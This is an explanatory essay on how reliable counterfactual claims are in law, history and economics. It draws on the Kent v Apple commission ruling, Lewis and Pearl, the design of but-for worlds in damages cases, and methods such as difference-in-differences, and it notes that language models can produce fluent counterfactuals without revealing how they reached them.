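# Machine-generated counterfactuals in high-stakes decisions: how reliable they are and how to examine them

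## What a counterfactual claim says and why it cannot be checked directly

A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen, or would have happened, under conditions that differ from the actual ones. Examples are "if the regulator had inspected the plant more often, it would have had fewer accidents" and "if the government dropped the tariff, prices would fall". Judgments of liability, damages and policy depend on counterfactuals because people usually measure the harm an act did by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Courts and economists have long experience of judging these claims. Anyone can now also get one from a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A counterfactual whose content a machine produced is called a machine counterfactual.

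Damages in the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Dr Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025) depended on a counterfactual. Kent sued Apple in London on behalf of about 36 million users of its devices, for between £1.2 billion and £2.2 billion. Apple charged app developers a headline commission of 30% and barred them from distributing iPhone apps, or taking payment inside them, except through Apple. The tribunal found that Apple had abused a dominant position. To award damages, it then had to decide what commission Apple would have charged between October 2015 and November 2024 without these restrictions.

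No record contains that number, so each side looked for a market where the missing competition existed. Kent's economist pointed to the Epic Games Store and the Microsoft Store, which sell PC games and charge 12%, and to a mathematical model that gave 15.1%. Apple pointed to the Google Play Store, which has rivals on Android phones but still charges 30%. On Apple's comparison, lifting the restrictions would have changed nothing and the damages would be nil. The Competition Appeal Tribunal rejected the comparison with Google because there were credible signs that Google also had market power, and it treated the economist's model only as an illustration. It took a range of 12% to 20% from the PC stores, including Steam, the largest, which charges its biggest sellers 20%. It then raised the bottom of the range to 15% to allow for Apple's brand and market position, and used the midpoint, 17.5%.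 The judges called their method "informed guesswork", an established phrase in English damages law. The tribunal set the counterfactual rate for payments inside apps at 10%, and found that developers had passed half of the overcharge on to users.

The tribunal refused Apple permission to appeal (Reuters, *Apple refused permission to appeal UK ruling on app store commissions*, 2025). By the following March, the Court of Appeal had scheduled a hearing on whether to grant permission itself and, if so, on the appeal (Zekaria, *Apple scheduled appeal bid to challenge UK class action ruling*, 2026). Higher judges may find fault with the tribunal's reasoning, but they cannot look up the counterfactual commission either.

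The "if" part of a counterfactual, here that Apple had not imposed the restrictions, is called the antecedent, and the "then" part is called the consequent. Lawyers and economists use the term "but-for world" for the world in which the disputed act did not occur. Statisticians express the same comparison with potential outcomes, which are the outcomes that one unit (a patient, a firm, a country) would have with and without a treatment. If Y(1) is the outcome with the treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it, the effect on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0).

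Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Van Buuren, in *Problem of causal inference*, gives the case of a patient, Joyce, who would live another four years on the standard treatment and one year after a new operation. The operation would shorten her life by three years, but the doctors can never observe that difference because they see only the outcome of the treatment they choose. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Neither waiting nor collecting more data about Joyce would reveal the missing outcome. A second patient is a different unit, and after the first treatment Joyce herself is no longer in the condition she was in when the doctors had to decide. An ordinary weather forecast can be checked against the next day's weather, but Y(0) for a treated unit can never be observed. Researchers can build a substitute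 for the missing outcome from other units, as economists do with their estimation methods.

### What would make a counterfactual true

Since at least the 1940s, philosophers have worked on what makes a claim about the but-for world true or false, given that nobody can observe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) sets out the main answers.

Goodman's problem, which Nelson Goodman posed in 1947, is which facts about the actual world we may keep when we suppose that a counterfactual's antecedent is true. His example was a match that nobody strikes. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true. It is true only because there is oxygen in the room, the match is dry, the air is still, and so on, with no obvious end to the list. We must therefore keep some actual facts to evaluate the claim. We cannot keep all of them, since they include the facts that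 the match did not light and that the room stayed dark. We could try to keep only the facts that would still have held if someone had struck the match, but that condition is itself a counterfactual, so the definition is circular.

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis separately developed the most popular answer among philosophers around 1970. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been, ranked by how close they are to the actual world. "If A had been so, C would have been so" is true when C holds in all the closest worlds where A holds. Lewis's more careful version doesn't assume that there are closest worlds. It requires some world with both A and C that is closer than any world with A and without C, and it counts the counterfactual as true by default if A holds in no world under consideration. The account explains why adding a detail to the antecedent can make a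 true counterfactual false, which ordinary logic handles badly. It may be true that if I had struck this match, it would have lit, but false that it would have lit if I had struck it in a room without oxygen. The added detail makes more distant worlds the relevant ones, and the match doesn't light in those.

Whether a counterfactual is true therefore depends on what "close" means. Lewis first took it to mean overall similarity. Kit Fine objected in 1975 with the example of Richard Nixon and a button that launches nuclear missiles. Had Nixon pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But overall similarity gives the wrong answer, because a world where he presses it, a wire fails and life goes on is far more like the actual world than one in ruins. Lewis replied by ranking what makes a world close. Avoiding large breaches of natural law matters most, followed by matching actual history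 perfectly over as long a stretch as possible, and then by avoiding small breaches. Rough resemblance gets little or no weight. The failed wire is a small breach that achieves only rough resemblance, so the world with the war is closer. Careful people reason in roughly this way when they keep history as it was, change one thing late, and let events run on.

Lewis's ranking does not cover every case. Suppose someone declines to bet on a coin, and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet heads, you would have won" sounds right, even though the toss came after the bet would have been placed and, on Lewis's ranking, could have gone either way. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. W. V. Quine's example is more troublesome for anyone who has to settle a dispute. If Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? The atom bomb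 is a sensible answer when the discussion is about Caesar's ruthlessness, and catapults are when it is about the weapons he knew. Two people can therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree about a counterfactual, because they hold different facts fixed.

Much of the argument over Apple's commission was of this sort. Apple said that in the but-for world its store would still be the only one preinstalled on iPhones, and that it would have begun to charge developers for its programming tools. It also wanted the Competition Appeal Tribunal to assume that the restrictions ended only on 1 October 2015, so that its commission would fall gradually as rivals arrived. The tribunal accepted that Apple would keep its strong brand, but found that it would not have materially changed how it charged for tools. It rejected the gradual fall because Apple would then have gained from its own abuse.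 That last ruling was a decision about what the law should compensate, which market data could not have settled.

### Observing, intervening and reasoning about a past case

A storm is more likely when a barometer falls, but pushing the needle down by hand does not affect the weather. The first case involves observing a value, and the second involves an intervention, which sets the value from outside. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, notes in *Causal, Casual and Curious* that if decision-makers confused the two, patients, for instance, would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely. Pearl introduced a notation to distinguish them. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone makes X equal x.

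The gap between the two can reverse a conclusion. Take an invented country with 200 industrial plants, 100 of them regulated.

| | Regulated plants | With accidents | Unregulated plants | With accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High hazard | 90 | 27 (30%) | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Low hazard | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 18 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 28 (28%) | 100 | 23 (23%) |

Regulated plants have a higher accident rate than unregulated ones, 28% against 23%. An insurer who knew only whether a plant was regulated would be right to use those rates to predict accidents, but a minister who read the difference as the effect of regulation would repeal a rule that works. Within each hazard class, regulated plants have the lower accident rate. Their overall rate is higher because the dangerous plants were regulated first.

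If regulated and unregulated plants within each hazard class are otherwise alike, regulating all 200 plants would lead to accidents at 30 of the 100 high-hazard plants and 10 of the 100 low-hazard ones, or 20% overall. Regulating none would lead to accidents at 50 and 20, or 35% overall. On this assumption, regulation lowers the accident rate by 15 percentage points, even though the raw comparison shows a rate 5 points higher among regulated plants. If the regulator also picked the worst plants within each class, the assumption is wrong and the true benefit is larger than 15 points.

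A claim about a past case requires more knowledge than either of these. Even perfect knowledge of the accident rates is not enough to determine whether a regulated, high-hazard plant that had an accident would also have had one without regulation. Of the 100 high-hazard plants, 30 would have an accident if regulated and 50 if not. The 30 may all be among the 50, in which case regulation prevents accidents at 20 plants and causes none, and the plant would have had an accident anyway. Or regulation may prevent accidents at all 50 and cause them at 30 others, say through badly designed safety equipment, in which case the plant would have had no accident without it. Both possibilities produce the same table, and a randomised trial would give the same results under either. To choose between them, an investigator has to know how regulation works inside a plant.

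The same distinction appears in English. *CoBe*, by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, uses a pair of sentences that philosophers have discussed since 1970, which have nearly identical wording but opposite answers. The first is "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did," which follows from the observation that Kennedy died of a shooting. The second is "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, Kennedy would have lived." To reach that conclusion, we keep the day as it was, with Oswald acting alone, remove his shot and work out the consequences.

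### Pearl's three steps

Pearl's method for the past case replaces closeness between worlds with a causal model, a set of equations each of which gives one variable as a function of its causes. An intervention cuts whatever normally determines the changed variable, sets it to the new value and leaves the other equations alone. In Pearl, in *Structural counterfactuals*|

The argument for this approach is that it needs much less machinery than a ranking of whole worlds. It also gives a working answer to Goodman's problem by keeping every fact that is not an effect of the antecedent. But somebody has to supply the model, and philosophers still dispute whether its equations can be understood without already relying on counterfactuals.

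Suppose that the yearly number of minor incidents at a plant follows the equation

incidents = 50 − 2 × inspections + u

where u stands for everything else about the plant, such as old machinery or an inexperienced crew, and averages zero across all plants. One plant had 5 inspections and 46 incidents. How many would it have had with 10 inspections?

1. Infer the background facts (Pearl calls this abduction). Since 46 = 50 − 10 + u, this plant has u = 6. It is somewhat worse than average.
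2. Change the variable (action). Set inspections to 10, whatever the reasons were for the actual 5.
3. Recompute (prediction). With u still at 6, incidents = 50 − 20 + 6 = 36.

Leaving out the first step gives 30, which is the right forecast for an average plant that someone decides to inspect ten times but the wrong answer for this one. Looking up plants that actually had 10 inspections can also mislead. If inspectors concentrate on troubled plants, whose u averages, say, 15, those plants will average 45 incidents, and more inspections will seem to have almost no effect.

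The answer of 36 depends on the assumptions that each inspection prevents two incidents at this plant, not merely on average, and that u would have stayed at 6. The plant's own record cannot confirm either one. If part of u was bad luck, such as a storm that flooded the site, the investigator must decide whether to include the storm in the alternative year. The LessWrong essay *What is a counterfactual* makes this point with a dice game, where knowing what would have happened after a different move requires knowing whether the player would have got the same roll.

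A language model can answer the question about the plant without doing any of this. It is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. That writing includes many causal claims, in accident reports, economic histories and arguments about what a government should have done. The model can therefore produce a plausible consequent for almost any antecedent by drawing on what usually accompanies it in text. Pearl argued that learning systems working in a purely statistical mode could not express questions such as "What if I had acted differently?" Language models can express them because people have written so many down, and a capable model given the equation above can work through the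 three steps and get 36. For a real plant, nobody supplies the equation. The model may then infer the background facts and hold them fixed, or it may substitute a more typical plant, the kind of error that Raghavan and colleagues test for. The model can write a confident paragraph around 36, 30 or 45, and the reader cannot tell from its fluency which calculation, if any, produced the number.

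## Specifying the alternative world and supporting the claim about it

The antecedent "Suppose the company had never signed those contracts" leaves open whether the company would have signed different contracts or none, and how its competitors would have reacted. Someone has to fill these gaps before anyone can estimate an outcome, and an economist or a language model without instructions may fill them without saying so. American courts have argued about such gaps for decades, because the way an expert fills them can change an award from millions of dollars to nothing.

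### Putting lawful conduct in place of the unlawful act

*Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages* (Allen, Brain and Lacerda, 2025), written for the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for judges, describes the usual American approach to measuring damages. The expert compares the actual world with a but-for world that differs only in the harmful act and its reasonably foreseeable economic consequences. Everything else stays the same, including any recession and the plaintiff's own bad management. If the expert also removed the recession, the defendant would have to pay for losses that the recession caused.

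The expert has to replace the unlawful act with proper conduct rather than just remove it, because the defendant would have done something else instead. Allen and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm, Copier Service, whose long-term contracts with customers unlawfully keep rivals out of the market. The rival's expert assumes a but-for world with no contracts, in which the rival could have bid for every customer. Copier Service's expert assumes medium-term contracts, which the firm says would have been lawful. Under that assumption, the rival wins far fewer customers and the damages are smaller. The two experts could agree on every sales figure and still reach very different damages estimates. The expert needs guidance from lawyers on which contracts a court would have allowed, but which of those the firm would have chosen is an economic question.

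A patent case, *Grain Processing v. American Maize*, depended on the same point. Grain Processing held a patent on a kind of maltodextrin, a starch product used in processed food, and American Maize infringed it for years. Grain Processing claimed the profits it would have made on the sales that American Maize took. That claim would be plausible if American Maize had simply had no product to sell, since its customers would have had to buy from another supplier. But after the courts had ruled out its earlier methods, American Maize developed a process that did not infringe in only two weeks, and its customers noticed no difference in the product. The trial judge concluded that American Maize would have used that process all along if it had respected the patent, so Grain Processing would have made no extra sales. He refused lost profits and awarded a 3% royalty. The federal appeals court for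 patent cases upheld the decision in 1999, although the lawful alternative had not been on the market during the period in dispute. It required proof that American Maize had had the equipment and know-how to switch.

Other people also behave differently in the but-for world. Suppose a printer maker has unlawfully shut out all other ink cartridge sellers. A rival claims the profits it would have made as the only newcomer, selling at the printer maker's actual price. In Allen and colleagues' account, the printer maker replies that more sellers would have entered and pushed the price down. The rival's calculation removes the unlawful act but keeps the high price that the act produced.

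### Matching the alternative world to the wrong

An expert can also build a coherent but-for world that answers a different question from the one before the court. In *Comcast v. Behrend*, cable subscribers in the Philadelphia area accused Comcast of gaining power over the local market by buying and swapping cable systems, and offered four theories of how this had raised prices. The trial court let them proceed as a class on only one, that Comcast had deterred companies from building a second cable network where one already existed. Their expert had put the damages at about $876 million by comparing actual prices with those in a world free of all four effects, and his model could not separate the four. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the subscribers could not bring a class action on that basis. It cited an earlier edition of the damages guide, under which the first step of any study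 is to translate the legal theory into an economic one. The model's but-for world left out three things that, for the purposes of the case, Comcast was entitled to have done, and the decision did not depend on any error in the arithmetic.

The matter gets stranger when several acts are in dispute. Allen and colleagues describe a defendant who has ruined a business in two ways, through contracts that exclude it from the market and through anticompetitive acquisitions. Either would have been enough alone. If the business would otherwise be worth, say, $10 million, the possible worlds look like this:

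| What the defendant does | Value of the business |
|---|---|
| Neither contracts nor acquisitions | $10 million |
| Acquisitions only | 0 |
| Contracts only | 0 |
| Both (the actual world) | 0 |

If a court finds both the contracts and the acquisitions unlawful, the but-for world contains neither, and the damages are $10 million, the whole value of the business. If it finds only one of them unlawful, the other stays in the but-for world, the business fails anyway, and the damages are zero. Calculating damages for each act separately and adding them up therefore gives zero instead of $10 million.

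Acts that work only in combination produce the opposite error. A long contract and a heavy penalty for leaving it may each do little harm without the other. Removing either one would then prevent nearly all of the harm, so the separate estimates for the two acts add up to almost twice the true total. An expert preparing for every possible verdict on ten such acts would need more than 1,000 studies, one for each combination.

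The same problem arises when an accident involves two failures, each sufficient to cause it. Removing either failure alone would not have prevented the accident, so an investigator who asks only about each one separately will conclude that neither mattered. The remedy is to also ask whether the accident would have happened without both, and someone who questions a language model about one failure at a time has to remember to do this.

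### What would have happened, and what the law prefers to assume

There is also no agreement on how closely the but-for world should match what would really have happened. *Loss Counterfactuals* (Teng, 2026) gives the example of a bicycle that belongs to B and that A negligently destroys. Without A's negligence, B might still have the bicycle, or C might have destroyed it in the same way later that day without being at fault. Both versions of the but-for world remove A's wrong, but B has lost a bicycle if C's act is left out and nothing if it is included.

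Teng argues that the rule in English private law is, and should be, to ask what would have happened without the wrong, so far as the parties can prove it. If the defendant can prove that the claimant would have been no better off without the wrong, the claimant has suffered no loss. Judges may depart from the rule, but each departure is an exception that needs its own justification. Teng calls the result a curated counterfactual. He complains that judges recite the rule in their classic statements of principle and then often curate without admitting it. He defends the rule because its counterfactual is the one most likely to be true, it suits reasoning about causes, and it is fair.

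Teng rejects the objection that A escapes payment only by luck, because C happened to be about to blunder. Teng also rejects the complaints that nobody can know or prove what would have happened. The rule is awkward because two equally careless people can owe very different sums. But making A pay would also be awkward, because B would end up better off than if A had been careful. The American guide includes a similar dispute over a house painter whose faulty paint peels within a month. Two months later, a hurricane arrives that would have ruined a proper paint job as well, and the painter argues that he should not have to pay for repainting.

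The London tribunal that set Apple's counterfactual commission seems to have curated in this sense when it ruled out a gradual fall in the commission. Its figure therefore reflects that ruling as well as a prediction, and anyone using it to estimate what app stores would charge under a new law would first need to remove the ruling's effect.

The answer to a counterfactual question can depend on how the change comes about as well as on what changes. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, asks what he would have eaten one morning if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. If his children had finished it, he would have eaten bread. If he had skipped the shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. His solution is to remove only the oatmeal, leave the bread, and ignore side effects such as his alarm at vanishing food. He argues that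 asking what would have happened in the most likely circumstances without oatmeal changes the question to one about those circumstances. It also starts a regress, because one can then ask how those circumstances would most likely have arisen.

Intelligence analysts get the opposite advice. The U.S. Army War College's *Counterfactual Reasoning* (2008), a guide by the philosopher Noel Hendrickson, begins with the "back-story", which is how the alternative comes about. The analyst then works through the events that follow and the consequences at the date of interest. The two pieces of advice suit different purposes. To measure the effect of one variable, we should change only that variable. But a minister who wants to know what will happen if there are fewer factory inspections has to consider how to reduce them, because sacking inspectors will have effects that telling them to stay at their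 desks will not.

### Bravado, dread and the need for a generalisation

Once the alternative world is specified, someone still has to give reasons for believing that the consequent would have followed. Sometimes there are enough comparable cases to use statistics, but often there is only one event, with a handful of documents and no comparable cases. In *If*, a study of counterfactuals in American law, Strassfeld (1992) found that judges in this position tended towards one of two extremes, which he called bravado and dread.

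Strassfeld's boldest example is a court that had to value the lost earnings of a young woman who had died. The court found that she would have become a legislative analyst instead of going to law school, then determined her starting salary, her promotions, when she would have had children and how long she would then have worked part-time. Strassfeld credits the court with knowing that much of this was conjecture and with weighing the evidence carefully. In another case, an appeals court told officials to decide whether a coal miner with black lung disease, who also smoked heavily, would have become totally disabled if he had never worked in a mine. If so, they would presumably also have had to work out how much earlier the coal dust had disabled him.

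The National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections, is at the other extreme. When an employer's misconduct ruined an election, the Board would order the employer to bargain with the union only if the union could show that it had once had majority support. Without that proof, the Board refused, however outrageous the misconduct and whatever evidence the union had that it would have won. It refused mainly because it doubted its ability to say how a fair election would have gone.

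Some of the dread courts express about speculating on what would have happened is insincere. In 1885 a Louisiana court heard the case of a Mrs Reynolds, who had hurried out of a lit railway waiting room onto unlit steps and fallen. The railway argued that she might have fallen even in broad daylight. The court dismissed this as a fanciful supposition, and so decided that she would not have fallen if the steps had been lit. In similar cases, other courts dismissed the injured side's account as speculative instead. Strassfeld cites a man who died on a steep, worn stairway without a handrail, where the court thought it conjecture to say what had caused his fall. Differences in the evidence did not explain which account the courts called speculative. Some of the variation between areas of law is principled, since courts demand more certainty for some claims than for others and sometimes shift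 the burden of proof.

Strassfeld also distinguishes negative from positive counterfactuals. A negative counterfactual is a claim about whether the harm would still have occurred without a suspected cause, such as "With lights on the steps, Mrs Reynolds would not have fallen." A positive counterfactual describes how events would have unfolded instead, as the account of the young woman's career does. Negative counterfactuals are usually easier to support because they are true in many alternative histories at once. The claim about Mrs Reynolds requires only that she reach the bottom of the steps safely, wherever she goes next. The career account requires one particular history out of all those in which the young woman lives. A court can therefore be sure that an accident killed someone and very unsure what the victim would have earned. A reader who asks a negative question and receives a detailed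 positive account can ignore most of the detail.

To support a counterfactual, Strassfeld looks for a generalisation that extends to cases that never occurred or, failing that, a close analogy. Some true generalisations don't extend this way. Virmajoki owns only Adidas shirts, but it doesn't follow that a shirt bought for him in a Nike store would have been an Adidas shirt. By contrast, we expect "People fall more often on steps they cannot see" to hold for people who never visited that station. The two kinds are hard to tell apart. If we define the first kind, accidental generalisations, as those that would have failed under other conditions, we are using one counterfactual to justify another, which is Goodman's problem again. In practice, the best evidence that a generalisation will extend to a new case is that it has already held in varied conditions.

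An analogy replaces the general rule with a particular case in which something like the antecedent occurred. The Apple tribunal reasoned this way when it looked to stores that sell PC games, and it disagreed with Apple about how close an analogy Google's store was. The analogy can also come from the person's own past. In cases about missing warnings and safety devices, courts have relied on evidence of habit, such as whether someone usually took the precaution in question.

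### Six criteria from the study of world politics

Historians face the same difficulty without a judge to end the argument. Many have wanted nothing to do with counterfactuals, and E. H. Carr called them parlour games. In 1996 the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for telling good ones from bad:

1. Clarity: state exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow.
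2. Logical consistency: the principles that connect the antecedent to the consequent must be compatible with each other and with the antecedent.
3. Minimal rewriting: change as few well-established historical facts as possible.
4. Fit with theory: the connecting principles should agree with well-established theoretical generalisations.
5. Fit with statistics: they should also agree with well-established statistical ones.
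6. Testable implications: the principles should imply something that researchers can check in the actual world.

Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, accepts most of this but makes it stricter. On clarity, he points out that "if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had not been assassinated in June 1914" covers several worlds. Austria's reaction might have depended on whether the gunman had missed, whether he had killed only the archduke's wife, or whether there had been no attempt at all. "No war" is equally vague, since it could mean no war between Austria and Serbia or no world war, either that summer or for years afterwards. Levy recommends a moderate amount of detail, because each added detail makes the antecedent less likely to have come about.

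Ambitious counterfactuals are often logically inconsistent. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, partly because people would have developed the internal combustion engine and the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a society able to build cars would also have been able to build railways. Tetlock and Belkin noted that this objection made one of Fogel's supporting arguments unusable but did not show that his conclusion was false. Levy adds that Fogel's supporters could instead suppose that laws or financial rules blocked railways but did not affect other technology.

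Virmajoki thinks the criterion is too strict. His example is a colony of bacteria that doubles every hour and has just reached 4,000. If there had been 8,000, there would be 16,000 an hour later. This counterfactual is clear, even though the colony could not have reached 8,000 by then, given its starting size and growth rate. He is right about the bacteria, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the extra ones got there. But Fogel's argument depended on how inventors behave in a world without railways, so it had to explain why that world had none.

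A counterfactual can also be inconsistent because the change it supposes has a side effect that would prevent the predicted outcome. *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) considers the claim that if Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, he would have ordered an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. This sounds reasonable because Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy, but for the same reason he might well have sent American forces to rescue the failing invasion at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba for the Soviets to put missiles in.

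Levy treats the last three criteria as parts of a single one and loosens the demand for statistics. No statistical law covers what a particular president would have done about a particular country, so he also accepts case studies and documents about what leaders intended. He also requires the analyst to get the starting conditions right, including the beliefs of the people involved, and not to predict too far ahead. The analyst should allow for events that would have returned history to its old course, and test the account against the best rival counterfactual.

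Simple arithmetic supports the warning about reaching too far, because the probability of a chain of events is the product of the probabilities of its links, each given the ones before. Lebow invents a chain in which Mozart lives to 65, founds a new artistic style, weakens romanticism and with it nationalism, and so prevents both world wars. If the chain has five links and each has an even chance, its probability is about 3%. With eight links it is about 0.4%. Every detail that could be wrong makes a story less probable, even though vivid detail can make it seem more believable. The low figure applies to only one of countless alternatives, so it does not mean that the actual course of history was inevitable.

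After an imagined change, events may still return to their original course, a possibility that is easy to overlook. A Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 supposedly triggered the escalation of the Vietnam War. McGeorge Bundy, then national security adviser, compared such attacks to streetcars, because anyone who missed one could expect another soon. Removing the attack from history might therefore have only delayed the escalation.

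### One counterfactual that passes and one that fails

The political scientist Frank Harvey has argued, against the conventional view, that the United States would probably still have gone to war in Iraq if Al Gore had won the presidency in 2000. Harvey's claim does well on the criteria. Its antecedent and consequent are clear. It requires only a tiny change to history, since Gore lost Florida, and with it the election, by 537 votes. Harvey also takes into account that Gore would have had different advisers and different relations with Congress, rather than changing only the president. According to Levy, he examines the beliefs of Gore and his likely advisers, public opinion, the failures of American intelligence, and how Gore would probably have dealt with Saddam Hussein. The statistical evidence is thin, as it must be for a single decision, but the argument has implications that one can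 check. If the pressure for war did not come only from George W. Bush and his circle, politicians outside that circle should have felt it too, and Hillary Clinton, for one, voted in the Senate to authorise force. Her vote is modest evidence, because Bush was in office and pressing for war when she cast it.

The historian Niall Ferguson's claim that a more militaristic Germany might have averted the First World War does much worse. It is clear enough, but it fails on minimal rewriting and on theory, and it leaves out the most predictable consequence of its own antecedent. In 1913 General Ludendorff proposed adding 300,000 men to the German army. Ferguson argues that Germany could have afforded them and that, feeling more secure, it would have behaved with more restraint. Lebow objects that the antecedent is a large rewrite of history, because the German chancellor never seriously considered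 the plan and Ferguson himself calls the extra spending "politically impossible". Lebow also points out that Ferguson gives no reason to think a stronger Germany would have been more peaceful, and that a bigger army could just as well have made its leaders more confident of winning. His last objection is that Ferguson assumes France and Russia would not have responded. If each had added half as many men as Germany, the German generals would have been in the same position as before.

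A counterfactual can meet the criteria and still be false. Lebow believes that the First World War would almost certainly not have happened if the archduke had survived. He argues that by 1917 Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to give up its plan for a quick attack on France and adopt a defensive strategy, which would have made war less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have seen this coming and had strong reason to fight first. Both men reason carefully from the same minimal rewrite but reach opposite conclusions. The criteria can help them organise their disagreement but not resolve it. To make progress, they would have to compare the evidence for the two paths, for instance on whether the other conditions that made war attractive to Germany in 1914 would have lasted two or three more years.

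People also apply such criteria selectively. Tetlock et al. (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts on world politics rejected claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims undermined their preferred explanation of the past. The tendency was strongest in experts with a high need for closure and simplicity. This is a good reason to write down the criteria before looking at the conclusion. In a guide for the U.S. Army War College, Hendrickson also points out that a counterfactual needs to be less plausible to merit scholarly discussion than to justify a decision. Historians and political scientists developed their rules for scholarly discussion.

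### Does minimal rewriting favour small causes?

Minimal rewriting has attracted the most criticism of the six. A stray bullet or a close election is easy to change on paper, but a political system or class structure is hard to change because whatever changed it would have changed much else. An analyst who follows the rule will therefore spend more time on triggers than on the conditions that made them dangerous. The historian Paul Schroeder argued that the rule leaves little of use, because a major change alters too much for anyone to trace the results and a minor one alters too little to explain what happened. The political scientist Steven Weber objected to a related demand, that causes and effects lie close together. In a passage that Lebow quotes with approval, Weber complained that this demand rewards people for varying only the factors they already understand.

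Some psychological evidence supports the critics. Strassfeld describes an experiment in which two psychologists asked people to set compensation for a man who had survived a plane crash and then died of exposure while walking to safety. People who read that he died a quarter of a mile from help awarded substantially more than those who read that he died 75 miles from it, although the loss was the same. His survival was easier to imagine when he died closer to help, and this apparently was enough to change their judgment. A rule that gives priority to easily imagined changes could make this tendency worse.

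Levy answers that the rule limits the size of the antecedent but not of the consequent. The archduke's assassination and the election of 2000 suggest that small changes can have very large effects. A small change that makes no difference is also informative. If another president would have gone to war in Iraq anyway, that supports a structural explanation, in which the causes were larger than the president. Levy also warns against treating the last link in a causal chain as the most important. A dropped pass near the end may lose a football game, but the rest of the game explains why one pass could decide it.

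These answers address Schroeder's complaint better than they address Weber's. They show that small rewrites can reveal large causes, but only indirectly, and they don't help someone whose question is about the large cause itself. Levy concedes, for example, that nobody could trace the consequences of the Soviet Union being a democracy in 1945, because whatever made it democratic would have changed so much else. Virmajoki sensibly concludes that minimal rewriting is useful advice but not a universal rule. A far-fetched change can still identify a real cause, but it is harder to evaluate because there are fewer actual cases to compare it with.

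Schroeder started with a different outcome, peace in 1914, and asked how much would have had to change to produce it, rather than making one small change and following its effects forward. He concluded that the necessary changes were too many and too difficult, so the war was close to unavoidable. Levy considers both approaches equally valid forms of counterfactual analysis. Schroeder's suits decision-makers who want to know whether any measure within their power would have prevented a disaster.

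In a lawsuit, the finding of liability fixes the antecedent, however large it is, and nobody may replace it with one whose effects are easier to trace. An analyst advising a government on a sweeping reform likewise has to assess the whole reform. A claim about its result deserves less confidence than a claim about a minor adjustment, even if the two read equally well.

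## How economists estimate what would have happened, and how accurate they have been

Economists can estimate numerically what would have happened if they have data on enough comparable cases, or detailed enough data on one market. Each of their methods depends on an assumption that the data can support but never fully confirm.

### Building the missing outcome from other times and places

Suppose the cement makers in an invented region, North, secretly agree to fix prices. A tonne cost €100 before the agreement and €130 while it was in force. A before-and-after comparison uses only these two prices. It takes the earlier one as the but-for price and gives an overcharge of €30 a tonne. This estimate is right only if nothing else would have changed the price. If fuel became more expensive over the same period, part of the €30 is due to the higher cost of fuel.

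A difference-in-differences estimate adds a comparison region, South, where the cement makers had no such agreement and the price rose from €80 to €96. The formula is

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Here that is (130 − 100) − (96 − 80) = 14. The overcharge is therefore €14, less than half the first figure, and the but-for price in North was €116.

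The two regions can start at different prices, but they must have parallel trends, meaning that without the cartel the price in North would have changed by as much as it did in South. The economist must choose whether to measure that change in euros or as a percentage. The southern price rose by €16, or 20%. If North's price would also have risen by 20%, it would have reached €120, and the overcharge is €10 a tonne, which is €4 less than if it would have risen by €16. On a million tonnes, the difference is €4 million. An economist with a long run of earlier prices can check which assumption held before the cartel, but not whether it would have continued to hold. South must also be unaffected by the cartel. If northern builders started buying there and pushed up the southern price, the estimate is too low.

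Another problem arises when units change at different dates, as when American states adopt a law one after another. The standard regression then uses some early adopters as the comparison for later ones. If the law's effect is still growing in the early states, the regression subtracts that growth from the result, and in theory it can give a negative effect for a law that had a positive effect everywhere. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to find and rerun 1,430 such estimates from 116 economics papers. Replacing the standard regression with a newer method reversed the sign in 12.0% or 14.9% of comparisons, depending on the newer method. Much of this was noise, as the two estimates had opposite signs and a statistically significant difference in only about 3% to 4% of comparisons. The flaw therefore seems less serious in practice than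 in theory, although Hull did not test whether the trends were parallel, which both the standard and newer methods require.

When no single region resembles the treated one, economists can use a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several untreated regions. They choose the weights so that the average closely follows the treated region before the change. If a mixture of 60% South and 40% West matched North's price month by month for ten years, economists can use the same mixture to estimate the but-for price once the cartel begins. A long, close match is better evidence than a comparison with one hand-picked neighbour. Economists must still assume that the mixture would have kept matching, and a shock that hit only North would look like an effect of the cartel.

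### Experiments and models

In a field experiment, researchers assign a treatment at random to some people or firms in their ordinary surroundings. Because only chance decides who gets it, the untreated group shows what would have happened to the treated group on average without the treatment, with a margin of error that statisticians can calculate. The remaining assumptions are more practical, such as that few participants drop out and that the treated do not affect the untreated. The result is an average for those participants and that version of the treatment, so it does not show what would have happened to any one person. Economists also cannot run experiments on many questions. For example, no authority would approve cartels or mergers at random.

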